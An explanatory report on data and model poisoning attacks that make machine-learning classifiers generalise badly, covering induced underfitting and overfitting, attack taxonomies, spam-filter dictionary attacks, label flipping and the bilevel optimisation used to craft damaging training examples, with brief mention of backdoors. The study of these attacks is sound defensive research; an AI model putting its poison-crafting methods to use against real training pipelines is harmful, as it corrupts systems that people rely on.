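# Poisoning attacks that make machine-learning models generalise badly: the main kinds, induced underfitting and overfitting, and defences

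## What it means for a model to generalise, underfit or overfit

A poisoning attack is deliberate interference with the training of a machine-learning model. The attacker may add bad examples to the training data, change the labels on good ones, or tamper with the training procedure. eCampusOntario's *Winning the Battle for Secure ML* (2025), an open textbook, lists features, labels, configuration settings and model weights among the things an attacker can manipulate. Attackers' aims vary, but *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) gives the general aim as maximising the model's generalisation error, which is its error on data it has not seen. An attacker can do this by stopping the model from learning anything useful, which is called underfitting, or by making it learn something that holds only in its training data, which is called overfitting. Both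 problems are also common when there is no attacker.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of labelling mangoes good or bad from two numbers between 0 and 1, one for colour and one for softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and a classifier divides the square into a good region and a bad one. The training data are mangoes that somebody has already measured and eaten. Image classifiers do the same with many more numbers per input. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.

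Training adjusts the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers in the function that determine where the boundary runs. A straight line across the mango square needs three parameters. The small neural network for handwritten digits used in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) has 669,706.

To search for good parameter values the engineer needs a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the labels. This is the loss. Counting mistakes would be the obvious choice, but the count usually stays the same when a parameter moves slightly, so it gives no hint of which way to go. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy instead. The model assigns each class a probability, and the loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the class on the label. A probability of 0.9 costs about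 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The training loss is the average over all n examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ loss(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here w stands for the parameters, f_w for the classifier they produce, x_i for the i-th input and y_i for its label. Gradient descent lowers this average step by step. It computes the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

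w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Neural networks use a stochastic version, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples (256 in Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments) and goes through the whole training set many times. Each full pass is an epoch. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, treat Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957 as an instance of the stochastic gradient method. The Perceptron sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes and corrected its coefficients after every mistake.

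This procedure does not check the labels, so a mislabelled mango counts in the sum like any other. It can even affect the parameters more than the others do, because once the model is confident of the right answer, the wrong label produces a large loss and the next step moves the parameters towards fitting that label.

### Why engineers hold data back

A model that reproduces every training label may have learned nothing about mangoes in general, so engineers usually split their data into training, validation and test sets. Gradient descent uses only the training set. The engineer uses the validation set to choose between models and settings, such as the learning rate or the number of epochs, and keeps the test set for a final measurement. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, warns that an engineer who chooses models by their test scores can overfit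 the test set too, and then has no unused data left to detect it. It adds that the line between validation and test data is unclear in practice.

The final test score is reliable if the engineer chooses the model before looking at the n test examples, because the score is then an average over independent draws. Hardt and Recht use Hoeffding's inequality to show that the chance of the true error rate exceeding the measured one by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). For 10,000 test images, the true error is therefore at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence. This guarantee doesn't apply to the training score, because the model's parameters depend on the training examples.

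All this assumes that the training and test data come independently from the same distribution, a condition that an attacker breaks by altering only the training data. According to the *Generalization* chapter, nothing follows when this condition fails unless we make some further assumption.

### Two terms of one error

On any data, error is the share of wrong answers, or 100% minus accuracy. The error that matters is the one on held-out data, and it splits into two parts:

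held-out error = training error + generalisation gap

Hardt and Recht call this identity "tautological, yet important". The generalisation gap is by definition the difference between the other two quantities, so the equation always holds. It is useful because the parts require different remedies.

A model underfits when most of its error on new data is already present in training. For example, a model that gets 40% of its training examples wrong and 41% of new ones has failed to learn the pattern, even though the gap between the two rates is small. A model overfits when the gap accounts for most of the error, as when it makes no errors in training but gets 30% of new examples wrong. Curve fitting illustrates both. A straight line fitted to points that lie along a bend misses the bend, while a polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, including the measurement noise, and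 can swing wildly between them.

A large network can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise well, though statisticians long treated a perfect training score as a symptom of overfitting. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a version of the image network Inception, with about 1.65 million parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It classified all of them correctly and scored between 85.75% and 89.31% on test images, depending on which standard precautions against overfitting were used. When they replaced all the labels with random ones and trained again, training accuracy was still 100%, but test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. The same network can therefore generalise well or memorise random labels, with the same perfect training score, depending on the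 labels it is given. Why it generalises so well on real labels is disputed. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem supports the popular explanation, that training algorithms have a built-in preference for simple solutions, and they add that in many settings a perfect fit still goes with poor generalisation. In a poisoning attack, then, the harm comes from what the training set contains rather than from a perfect fit in itself.

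### Three accuracies instead of two

With clean data, "accuracy on the training set" means one thing. After poisoning it can mean two, because the examples the model received differ from what they would have been without the attack. Three figures need to stay apart:

- accuracy on the training data as given, with whatever the attacker did to them;
- accuracy on the same examples with their true content and true labels (an example that the attacker invented outright has no true version and drops out);
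- accuracy on clean held-out data.

If someone swaps the labels on five good and five bad mangoes in a set of 50 good and 50 bad, there are still 50 labels of each kind. A model that memorises every altered label scores 100% against those labels but 90% against the true ones, because it is wrong about the ten swapped mangoes. A model that answers "good" for every mango scores 50% against either set of labels. It will also score 50% on new mangoes if good and bad are equally common among them.

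The memoriser's accuracy on new mangoes depends on how it extends the labels it has memorised. Suppose it copies the label of the nearest mango it has seen. If the two classes lie well apart and the mangoes with swapped labels are scattered evenly, about one new mango in ten lands next to a wrong label, and held-out accuracy is about 90%. If the memoriser is instead a lookup table that guesses at random between the two classes for any mango it hasn't seen, held-out accuracy is 50%. The first two figures are the same in both cases, so the third can't be inferred from them.

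A model that finds the true boundary and ignores the ten bad labels scores 90% on the data as given and 100% on the other two, so its generalisation gap is minus ten points. The memoriser would look better to anyone who checked only the training score.

Baygorrea and Gomes's digit network passed through both of these states in a single training run. They gave a randomly chosen wrong label to 20% of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After five epochs, the network's predictions matched 79.0% of the labels as given. It still predicted the true digit for 96.3% of the mislabelled images, so its accuracy against the true labels was about 98%. Accuracy on clean test images peaked at around the same time, at 97.3%. By epoch 200, the network's predictions matched 99.2% of the labels as given, and it had memorised 97.9% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy against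 the true labels had fallen to about 80%, and its test accuracy to 85.5%, compared with a test accuracy of 98.5% for the same network trained with clean labels. Test accuracy ended higher than accuracy against the true labels because the network had not memorised wrong labels for the test images. Final test accuracy was 65.9% when 40% of the training labels were wrong and 20.0% when 80% were wrong.

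Changing the content of the examples can widen the gap between training and validation accuracy much further. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, left the CIFAR-10 labels alone and altered every training image, moving each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, reached 99.99% accuracy on the altered images it was trained on, but only 6.16% on the same images without the alterations and 6.25% on clean validation images, which is worse than guessing. Trained on the original images, it scores 94.56% on the validation images. The network had fitted the alterations, which predicted the label only in its training data.

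The generalisation gap hides this difference, but a little arithmetic brings it out. Write E_given, E_true and E_clean for the three errors, in the order of the list above. Then:

E_clean = E_given + (E_true − E_given) + (E_clean − E_true)

The generalisation gap is the sum of the two brackets. The first is the part that comes from the difference between the data as given and the truth, and the second compares old examples with new ones, both clean. For the altered images the sum is 0.01 + 93.83 − 0.09 = 93.75 points of error, almost all of it in the first bracket. For the digits with 20% wrong labels it is roughly 0.8 + 19.2 − 5.5 = 14.5. When a model overfits clean data, the first bracket is zero and the whole gap is in the second.

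| What happened in training | Training data as given | Same examples, true content and labels | Clean held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned the pattern from clean data | High | High (same figure) | High |
| Underfitting | Low | Low | Low |
| Overfitting to accidents of clean data | High | High (same figure) | Low |
| Overfitting to wrong labels | High | Reduced by about the share of wrong labels | Reduced, by an amount that varies with the model |
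| Overfitting to altered content | High | Low | Low |
| The model learned the pattern despite wrong labels | Reduced by about the share of wrong labels | High | High |

The last column requires clean held-out data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, points out that a model with visibly reduced accuracy would not pass a user's validation, but this assumes the user has clean examples to validate on. An engineer who collects a poisoned dataset and splits it at random gets a validation set with the same share of poison. In the mango case this does limited harm, because the model with the true boundary would still score higher on such a set (90%) than the nearest-mango memoriser (about 82%). With altered images the harm could be much greater, because the validation images may carry the same alterations, and a model that has learned only those alterations can then score well.

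No row of the table proves an attack. A model can underfit because it is too simple for the task or because someone stopped training it too early. It can overfit because it has too few training examples, and Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning*, a publisher's summary of a textbook chapter, lists noisy or mislabelled samples among the common causes. A careless taster who mixes up five good mangoes and five bad ones produces the same numbers as a saboteur who swaps them, so telling the two apart takes evidence about where the labels came from.

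## How training-time attacks are classified

Security researchers classify poisoning attacks mainly by what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* applies this scheme to about 45 attacks on image models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as voluntary guidance, and it also covers attacks on finished models. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on neural networks along seven dimensions, including how well the attacker hides the changes and whether the attack adapts over time.

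The NIST taxonomy and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* agree closely, but they are not independent. Vassilev and colleagues say that the earlier survey inspired their classification of poisoning, and Alina Oprea of Northeastern University worked on both.

### What the attacker wants

An availability attack, also called an indiscriminate or untargeted attack, lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs in general. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks in computer security were availability attacks. In 2006 one group misled a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. In 2008 another group made a spam filter block more legitimate mail by giving it training examples of spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The attacker can also be the data's owner. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) notes that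 researchers who want to protect people's data from unwanted training have set up the problem in much the same way.

A targeted attack causes errors on chosen inputs while overall accuracy stays normal. If the attacker makes a model misclassify one chosen image in a test set of 10,000, measured accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

The same attack is sometimes classified differently in different surveys. Koh and Liang altered training images for a classifier that told dogs from fish. Qiu reports that two altered training images per test image made the model misclassify 77% of 591 test images, and lists the attack as indiscriminate. Vassilev and colleagues list it as targeted. That seems more accurate, because each test image had its own pair of altered training images, so the 77% is the success rate over many separate attacks, not the damage done by a single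 pair.

A subpopulation attack falls between an attack on a single image and one on the whole test set. The attacker picks a group of inputs, defined by shared features or by a clustering algorithm, and causes errors across the group. Both Vassilev and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues count this as targeted. Its effect on held-out accuracy depends on the size of the group, so the boundary between targeted and availability attacks is a matter of degree. If the group makes up 2% of all inputs and the attack adds errors on half of it, held-out accuracy falls by one percentage point. If the group makes up 40%, the same success rate lowers accuracy by 20 points, and the victim might reasonably call it an availability attack.

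Sources also disagree on what to call these attacks. In computer security, an attack on availability keeps users from a service, and an attack on integrity makes the service do the wrong thing. Poor accuracy could fit either definition. Vassilev and colleagues treat a general loss of accuracy as a loss of availability, since nobody can use the model. In its list of risks for large language models, the software-security foundation OWASP instead classes data poisoning as an integrity attack, because it harms the model's predictions (*LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*). Qiu also uses "integrity" for several attacks that lower overall accuracy.

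"Availability" can also cover attacks that leave accuracy unchanged. For example, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* includes sponge poisoning, which makes a model slower to answer. In this report, an availability attack always means one that lowers accuracy.

### Why backdoors fall outside

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. In BadNets, the first such attack, Gu and colleagues (2017) added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as one chosen class. The trained classifier assigned that class to any image with the patch.

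*Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives a formal version of the contrast with availability attacks. Write F for the trained classifier, (x, y) for a clean example with its true label, and E for the average over such examples. An availability attacker tries to make this quantity large:

E[loss(F(x), y)]

A backdoor attacker tries to make a different quantity small:

E[loss(F(x ⊕ T), t)]

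Here x ⊕ T is the input with the trigger T added, and t is the label the attacker wants. The attacker must also keep accuracy on clean inputs high, because a classifier that labelled every input t would fully satisfy the second aim, but its owner would reject it after seeing its test score.

A successful backdoor leaves all three of the accuracies from the previous section high. The model learns the ordinary pattern plus an extra rule that has no visible effect until someone presents the trigger. Backdoors are therefore outside the scope of a study of attacks that make models generalise badly. Most targeted attacks are excluded for the same reason, as are the fairness and robustness attacks that Zhao and colleagues describe, which leave accuracy normal but make the model more biased or easier to fool with altered inputs.

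*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) classifies backdoors as a type of targeted attack, while *Wild Patterns Reloaded* puts them in a separate class because the attacker must also alter inputs after training. The distinction doesn't matter for this report, since both kinds of attack leave held-out accuracy roughly unchanged.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design and settings. This is often unrealistic, but researchers study it because a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker should also withstand attackers who know less.

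A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the victim's data and model, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Taxonomies differ on how to classify the most common case, in which the attacker cannot see the victim's data or model. She collects similar data, trains a substitute model and prepares poison that works against the substitute, hoping it will also work against the victim. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as a grey-box method. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* has no grey-box class and calls it a black-box transfer attack. Zhao and colleagues also put substitute models under black-box attacks.

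Qiu uses a stricter test, in which a white-box attacker has both the training algorithm and the labelled examples, a grey-box attacker has one of them, and a black-box attacker has neither. None of the 11 attacks in Qiu's comparison is purely black-box by that test. Vassilev and colleagues, however, describe plain label flipping as a black-box attack, because mislabelling examples takes no knowledge of the model. Readers therefore learn little from the label "black-box" unless the researchers also say what the attacker had.

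*Wild Patterns Reloaded* adds the inputs that the model will receive after training as a third item, alongside the model and the training data. A targeted attacker usually needs to know these inputs in advance, since poison made for one image isn't expected to work on another. An availability attacker doesn't need this knowledge, because errors on any ordinary input are enough.

### What the attacker can change

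Zhao and colleagues distinguish attackers who change only labels, attackers who change only inputs, and attackers who change both or invent examples outright. This covers the data but leaves out the rest of training. Vassilev and colleagues add control of the model and control of the source code. Put together, the attacker may be able to:

- change the labels of existing examples;
- change the features of existing examples;
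- add new examples;
- make small changes to every example;
- choose the order in which training uses the examples;
- set the starting weights, which are the parameter values before the first step of training;
- send false updates to a model that many participants train together.

Label flipping takes little effort, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may require a large share of bad labels to reduce a model's overall performance. People can also spot the wrong labels, such as "truck" on a picture of a cat. A clean-label attack avoids this because every altered example still has a label that a person would accept. This kind of attack is realistic when the attacker doesn't control the labels. For example, an attacker can upload a malicious file to a security company's collection, but antivirus software assigns the label.

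Qiu points out that images with clean labels may still contain small alterations that a person overlooks. Of the attacks in that survey, only the reordering attack leaves every image and label untouched. It changes only their order, so an engineer could inspect the whole dataset and find nothing.

An attacker who controls the source code can also attack the model without changing the data. Vassilev and colleagues cite the Dropout Attack, which exploits dropout, a standard precaution against overfitting that switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network during training. By controlling which units are switched off, the attacker can lower the model's accuracy on selected classes.

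The attacker's budget limits how much tampering is allowed. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* measures it as a share of the training set and calls up to 10% small, up to 30% medium and anything above that high. This measure suits added examples and flipped labels, but it works badly for some other attacks. Fowl and colleagues made tiny changes to 100% of their training images, while a reordering attack can do harm without altering any examples. In federated learning, where participants train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server, the natural measure is the share of participants the attacker controls. Budgets in different units can't be ranked against each other, so comparing budget sizes is meaningful only between attacks of the same kind.

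### Where the training takes place

The training setting determines which of these changes an attacker can make. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes three settings: a user may train a model from scratch on data collected from outside, fine-tune a model that somebody else has trained, or hand the whole job to an outside company. In the last setting, the attacker can be the company itself, and the user never sees the training.

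The survey argues that attacks on accuracy are not feasible when training is outsourced, because the user will test the model and reject it. This is right if the attacker wants the model to be used, but less convincing if the attacker only wants to deny the victim a working model. Zhao and colleagues point out that a victim of label flipping may notice the abnormal test errors, but only after paying for the training run.

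Models that keep learning after release give attackers more chances to poison them. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training, but they list several documented cases, including three in which the system learned continuously from what outsiders sent it. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. People also submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, so that it would misclassify that family of programs.

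### Two meanings of "model poisoning"

Model poisoning, in the broad sense, is any attack that produces a damaged model, including through bad training data. OWASP comes close to this usage. It uses the heading "data and model poisoning" but defines only data poisoning before discussing malware hidden in shared model files.

In the narrow sense, model poisoning means directly changing a model's parameters or the updates to them. The usual example is a participant in federated learning who sends the server a false update. The participant may not need any bad data, because they can choose the numbers in the update directly. From here on, "model poisoning" has this narrow sense, and "data poisoning" means adding, changing or relabelling training examples.

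Sources that use the term narrowly draw the line in different places. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues ties model poisoning to control of the model, but under "poisoning attacks" it also mentions changes to the training process itself. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have protection against both data and model poisoning where appropriate. Its text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies "model poisoning" to the manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". That describes a tampered model that a company downloads and fine-tunes, but not obviously a false update in federated learning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, by contrast, counts control over the learning process as a form of data poisoning.

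Attacks on the order of the data don't fit well under either data poisoning or model poisoning, because the examples are all genuine and the attacker doesn't change the parameters directly. They are still poisoning attacks, because the attacker deliberately interferes with training. Tampering with the starting weights is model poisoning in the narrow sense, since it sets the parameters directly, even if nobody interferes with the training that follows.

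### Sorting attacks by the kind of misfit

None of these taxonomies has a class for attacks that induce underfitting or overfitting. They sort attacks by their effect on accuracy and by which inputs they affect. Zhao and colleagues mention overfitting when they discuss label flipping, citing Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' finding that networks can memorise random labels, but they don't build a category on it. A newer scheme from Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, is even less related to how a model fails to generalise. It sorts attacks by whether they run from data to model or from model to data, and puts poisoning in the same class as jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get round a finished model's safety rules.

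Qiu's survey defines the aim of poisoning by generalisation error. It also gives an example of an availability attack in which injected data stop a model from learning features and patterns, which amounts to induced underfitting. Its closing open questions are whether an attacker could cause vanishing gradients, so that each training step hardly changes the parameters, whether poor starting weights could leave a model unable to recover, and whether an attacker could steer training to a point where it stalls. In each case the model would fail on its own training data as well as on new data.

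No standard category separates attacks that cause underfitting from those that cause overfitting, because the effect depends on the victim model as well as the attack. A linear classifier cannot memorise a few bad examples, so they either move its decision boundary or have little effect. A large network can memorise them individually. Even a single network can respond differently at different points in its training, as Baygorrea and Gomes's digit network did.

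The split is therefore an interpretation of how the attacks work, and a given attack may fit both categories. It is useful mainly for helping an engineer decide where to look. Vassilev and colleagues say that monitoring a model's accuracy usually reveals an availability attack. The training score is enough to detect underfitting, but detecting overfitting requires clean held-out data.

The table applies this reading to six kinds of attack. "Mixed" marks entries that don't fit cleanly into one class. In the table, regularisation strength (λ) sets how strongly training penalises large parameters, and a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in real-world data.

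| Attack | Goal | What the attacker changes | How to measure the budget | Kind of misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added bad examples | Availability | Adds examples with chosen features and labels | Share of the training set, usually small | Mixed: a simple model tends to underfit, and a flexible one can memorise the bad examples |
| Choice of regularisation | Availability | Examples that influence the choice of λ | Share of the examples | Mixed: underfitting if λ ends up too high, overfitting if it ends up too low |
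| Data order and starting weights | Availability | The sequence of examples, or the parameters before training | Extent of control over training; no altered examples | Chiefly underfitting |
| Unlearnable images | Availability, often to protect the owner's data | Small changes to images, with labels left alone | Size of each change, and share of images changed (up to 100%) | Overfitting to a shortcut |
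| Malicious updates in federated learning | Availability | Updates to the shared model | Share of participants | Chiefly underfitting |
| Corrupted web data for generative models | Mixed: general quality, or output on one subject | Text, images or captions that developers collect from the web | Share of a very large dataset, or number of documents | Mixed: the model learns false associations, or its output gets worse in general |

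## Adding a small share of bad examples

An attacker who can't alter a victim's existing data can often add to it, for instance by sending email to a spam filter that learns from incoming mail. The added examples are usually a few per cent of the training set, so each one has to change the model much more than an ordinary example does.

### Two early attacks

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 technical report in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision (the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

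In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, used the same weakness to disable SpamBayes, a popular filter. SpamBayes gives every word w a score based on how many spam and legitimate messages contain it:

score(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. A score near 1 indicates spam. The filter classifies a new message by combining the scores of its words, using at most the 150 scores furthest from 0.5.

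In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that each contain a whole dictionary. The victim correctly labels them as spam, which raises the spam score of every word in them. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "gasket" appears in five legitimate messages and no spam. Adding 101 dictionary messages raises its score from 0 to 0.95. A common word that appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages rises only from 0.09 to 0.23. SpamBayes also smooths these raw scores towards a prior value, which matters most for words it has seldom seen. The attack therefore does most of its harm through rare words.

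Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a collection based on the Enron company's email. Adding 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. These messages contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a set of Usenet newsgroup posts. An ordinary English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. The attack was much larger when measured in words rather than messages. At 204 messages, the Usenet version added about 6.4 times as many words as the original training set contained.

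The filter fits this poison by learning that the attack messages are spam, but it then misclassifies more of the legitimate mail it has already seen. It has only one score per word, so it can't treat messages that contain a whole dictionary differently. Errors rise on both genuine training messages and new ones, so the result is closer to underfitting than to overfitting.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used calculus rather than a dictionary to construct bad examples. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Its training loss, the hinge loss, is zero for examples safely on the correct side and grows steadily for the others. Biggio and colleagues took an image from one class, gave it the other class's label, and changed its pixels in small steps, each in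 the direction that most increased the SVM's loss on a separate validation set. They recomputed the SVM after every step.

They tried this on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, adding a single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The mislabelled image did much less harm before they optimised its pixels, so most of the damage came from the optimisation. However, the attacker had large advantages. She knew all the training data, chose the added image's label, and faced a very small training set. Biggio and colleagues also held the strength of regularisation fixed, although it affects how far one example can move the boundary.

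They did not report how well the SVM fitted its training data. Each image has 784 pixel values, and there were only 101 images, so even a linear boundary can fit almost any set of labels. The SVM probably fitted the bad image by tilting its boundary, which would make this a case of overfitting. The usual rule that linear models can't memorise bad examples holds only when examples clearly outnumber features.

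### How one example can move a whole model

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a straight line through the origin, y = wx, fitted by least squares. The slope that minimises the sum of squared errors is

w = Σ x_i y_i / Σ x_i²

For the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) this gives w = 14/14 = 1, a perfect fit. If an attacker adds the point (4, −4), the numerator becomes 14 − 16 = −2 and the denominator 14 + 16 = 30. The slope falls to −2/30, or about −0.07, so one bad point out of four has removed the trend.

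The fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes y/x of the individual points, with weights x². The three good points all have slope 1 and a combined weight of 14, while the bad point has slope −1 and a weight of 16. A point's leverage is its share of the total weight, x_i² / Σ x_j². The bad point's leverage is 16/30, or 53%, though it makes up only 25% of the data. If the attacker had added (1, −1) instead, which has the same slope but lies closer to the origin, w would have fallen only to 0.87. With (10, −10), it would have fallen to −0.75.

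Moving the bad point further out makes it more powerful, and for least squares there is no limit to its effect. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) proves that an attacker can produce any chosen parameters with any share of poison above zero, if the added points can take any value. In practice their values are usually restricted, because a quantity such as a person's age can't be 4,000 and a filter can reject extreme values. However, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes points designed to avoid such filters.

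The line with slope −0.07 underfits. It misses all four points by a wide margin, predicting −0.13 at x = 2, for example, where the data have 2. A more flexible model would fail differently on the same data. The cubic curve

y = x − (4/3)(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

passes exactly through all four points, including the bad one. At x = 2.5 it gives 3.0, not far from the true 2.5. But at x = 3.5 it gives 1.0, and at x = 0 it gives 8. Training error is zero and the harm appears only on new data, so the cubic has overfitted. The same bad point causes underfitting in one model and overfitting in the other.

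### The attacker's optimisation problem

Finding the worst possible examples is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Write D_tr for the clean training data, D_p for the added examples and D_val for a clean validation set that stands in for future data. The attacker solves

max over D_p of L(D_val, w*), where w* minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training run. The attacker solves the outer problem and can influence the validation loss only by changing what the victim learns.

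An attacker can try to maximise the same training loss that the victim minimises, but examples that are hard to fit don't necessarily harm predictions on other examples. When Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tried this on MNIST in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, the accuracy of a convolutional network, the standard type for images, rose by 0.42 percentage points.

To improve a poisoned example step by step, the attacker needs to know how the validation loss changes when the example moves. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss is zero. A small change to a poisoned example disturbs that balance, and retraining shifts the parameters just enough to restore it. This reasoning gives the gradient for a poisoned example with features x:

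dL_val/dx = −(∂²L_train/∂x∂w) · H⁻¹ · ∇_w L_val

The last factor, ∇_w L_val, gives the direction in parameter space that increases validation loss fastest. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, and it measures how sharply the training loss rises as the parameters move in each direction. The first factor measures how much moving the example shifts the gradient of the training loss away from zero.

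The attacker can change the bad point's y-value as well as its x-value, and the same formula applies. We can check this with the straight line. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, changing y by one unit changes the gradient by 4, and the Hessian is Σ x² = 30. Lowering y by 1 should therefore lower the slope by 4/30, or about 0.13. Refitting with (4, −5) does lower it by that amount, from −0.07 to −0.20.

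For an SVM, the attacker can calculate this gradient exactly, as Biggio and colleagues did, provided each step is small. The calculation is much harder for large neural networks. Even Baygorrea and Gomes's small digit network has a Hessian with about 450 billion entries, one for every pair of parameters, which is far too large to invert. The formula also assumes that training has reached an exact minimum with a well-behaved Hessian, but Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) point out in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* that engineers rarely train networks that far. Constraints on the victim's parameters are another problem, which *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) handles by replacing the ordinary derivative with a one-sided version.

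Attackers therefore use approximations. Zhao and colleagues trace the first use on neural networks to a 2017 method called back-gradient descent, which differentiates through a limited number of training steps instead of solving the inner problem. Others estimate the product of H⁻¹ and the validation gradient without computing H in full. Some replace H with the identity matrix, which is fast but discards all curvature information. Liao and colleagues propose a compromise that approximates the curvature one layer at a time, and report that it outperforms the cruder approximations.

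### Choosing the bad model first

An attacker who follows the gradient uphill can get stuck at a set of examples that no small change makes more damaging, even though much more damaging sets exist. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by having the attacker first pick a bad model, called the target, and then look for examples that lead training to it. According to Lu and colleagues (2022), attackers usually get the target by training on data with a much larger share of flipped labels than they could add in the attack.

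The second stage repeats three steps:

1. Train a model on the clean data plus the poison chosen so far.
2. Search all possible examples for the one on which this model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most.
3. Add that example to the poison.

The target model has a lower loss than the current model on each added example, so retraining tends to bring the current model closer to the target. Suya and colleagues measure the remaining distance as the most by which the current model's loss exceeds the target's on any possible example. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, they prove that this distance shrinks at least as fast as log(T)/T after T added examples. The SVM and logistic regression both use convex losses, which have no local minima other than the global minimum. The model approaches the target faster when the target has a low loss on the clean data, because the poison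 then has less to counteract.

They also prove a lower bound on the number of examples needed. With too few, some other model always has a lower total loss than the target, so training will not produce the target.

Their experiments on linear SVMs show that the number of bad examples an attacker needs depends heavily on the task. One dataset, Dogfish, has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features. Adding 32 examples (1.8% of the clean set) cut test accuracy from 98.5% to 89.8%, and adding 169 (9.4%) cut it to 71.7%. The other dataset has 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. Adding 1,737 examples (13%) cut accuracy from 98.9% to 94.6%, and adding 6,192 (48%) cut it to 85.9%. Even the best attack would need at least 874 examples (6.7% of the clean set) to produce the first of these digit models, though a different model with the same error rate might need fewer.

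One likely reason for the contrast is that Dogfish has more features than training images, which leaves many directions in which the clean data hardly constrain the boundary. The Dogfish SVM could therefore also have fitted both the clean and the poisoned examples, but test accuracy alone doesn't show whether it did. On the digits, with 784 features and over 13,000 clean images, a linear model is much less able to fit training images better than new ones. Its errors on clean training images probably rose along with its test errors, which would be underfitting.

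### Random wrong labels

Label flipping needs none of this mathematics. It alters examples instead of adding them, but the effect is like replacing a good example with a bad one. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares three standard classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Khan and Abusaqer gave random wrong labels to 5%, 10% or 20% of the 8,000 training images, trained each model on them, and tested it on 2,000 clean images.

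Two of the models, logistic regression and the linear SVM, separate classes with linear boundaries. The third is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree classifies images through a series of yes-or-no tests on pixel values.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Points lost at 5% | Points lost at 10% | Points lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
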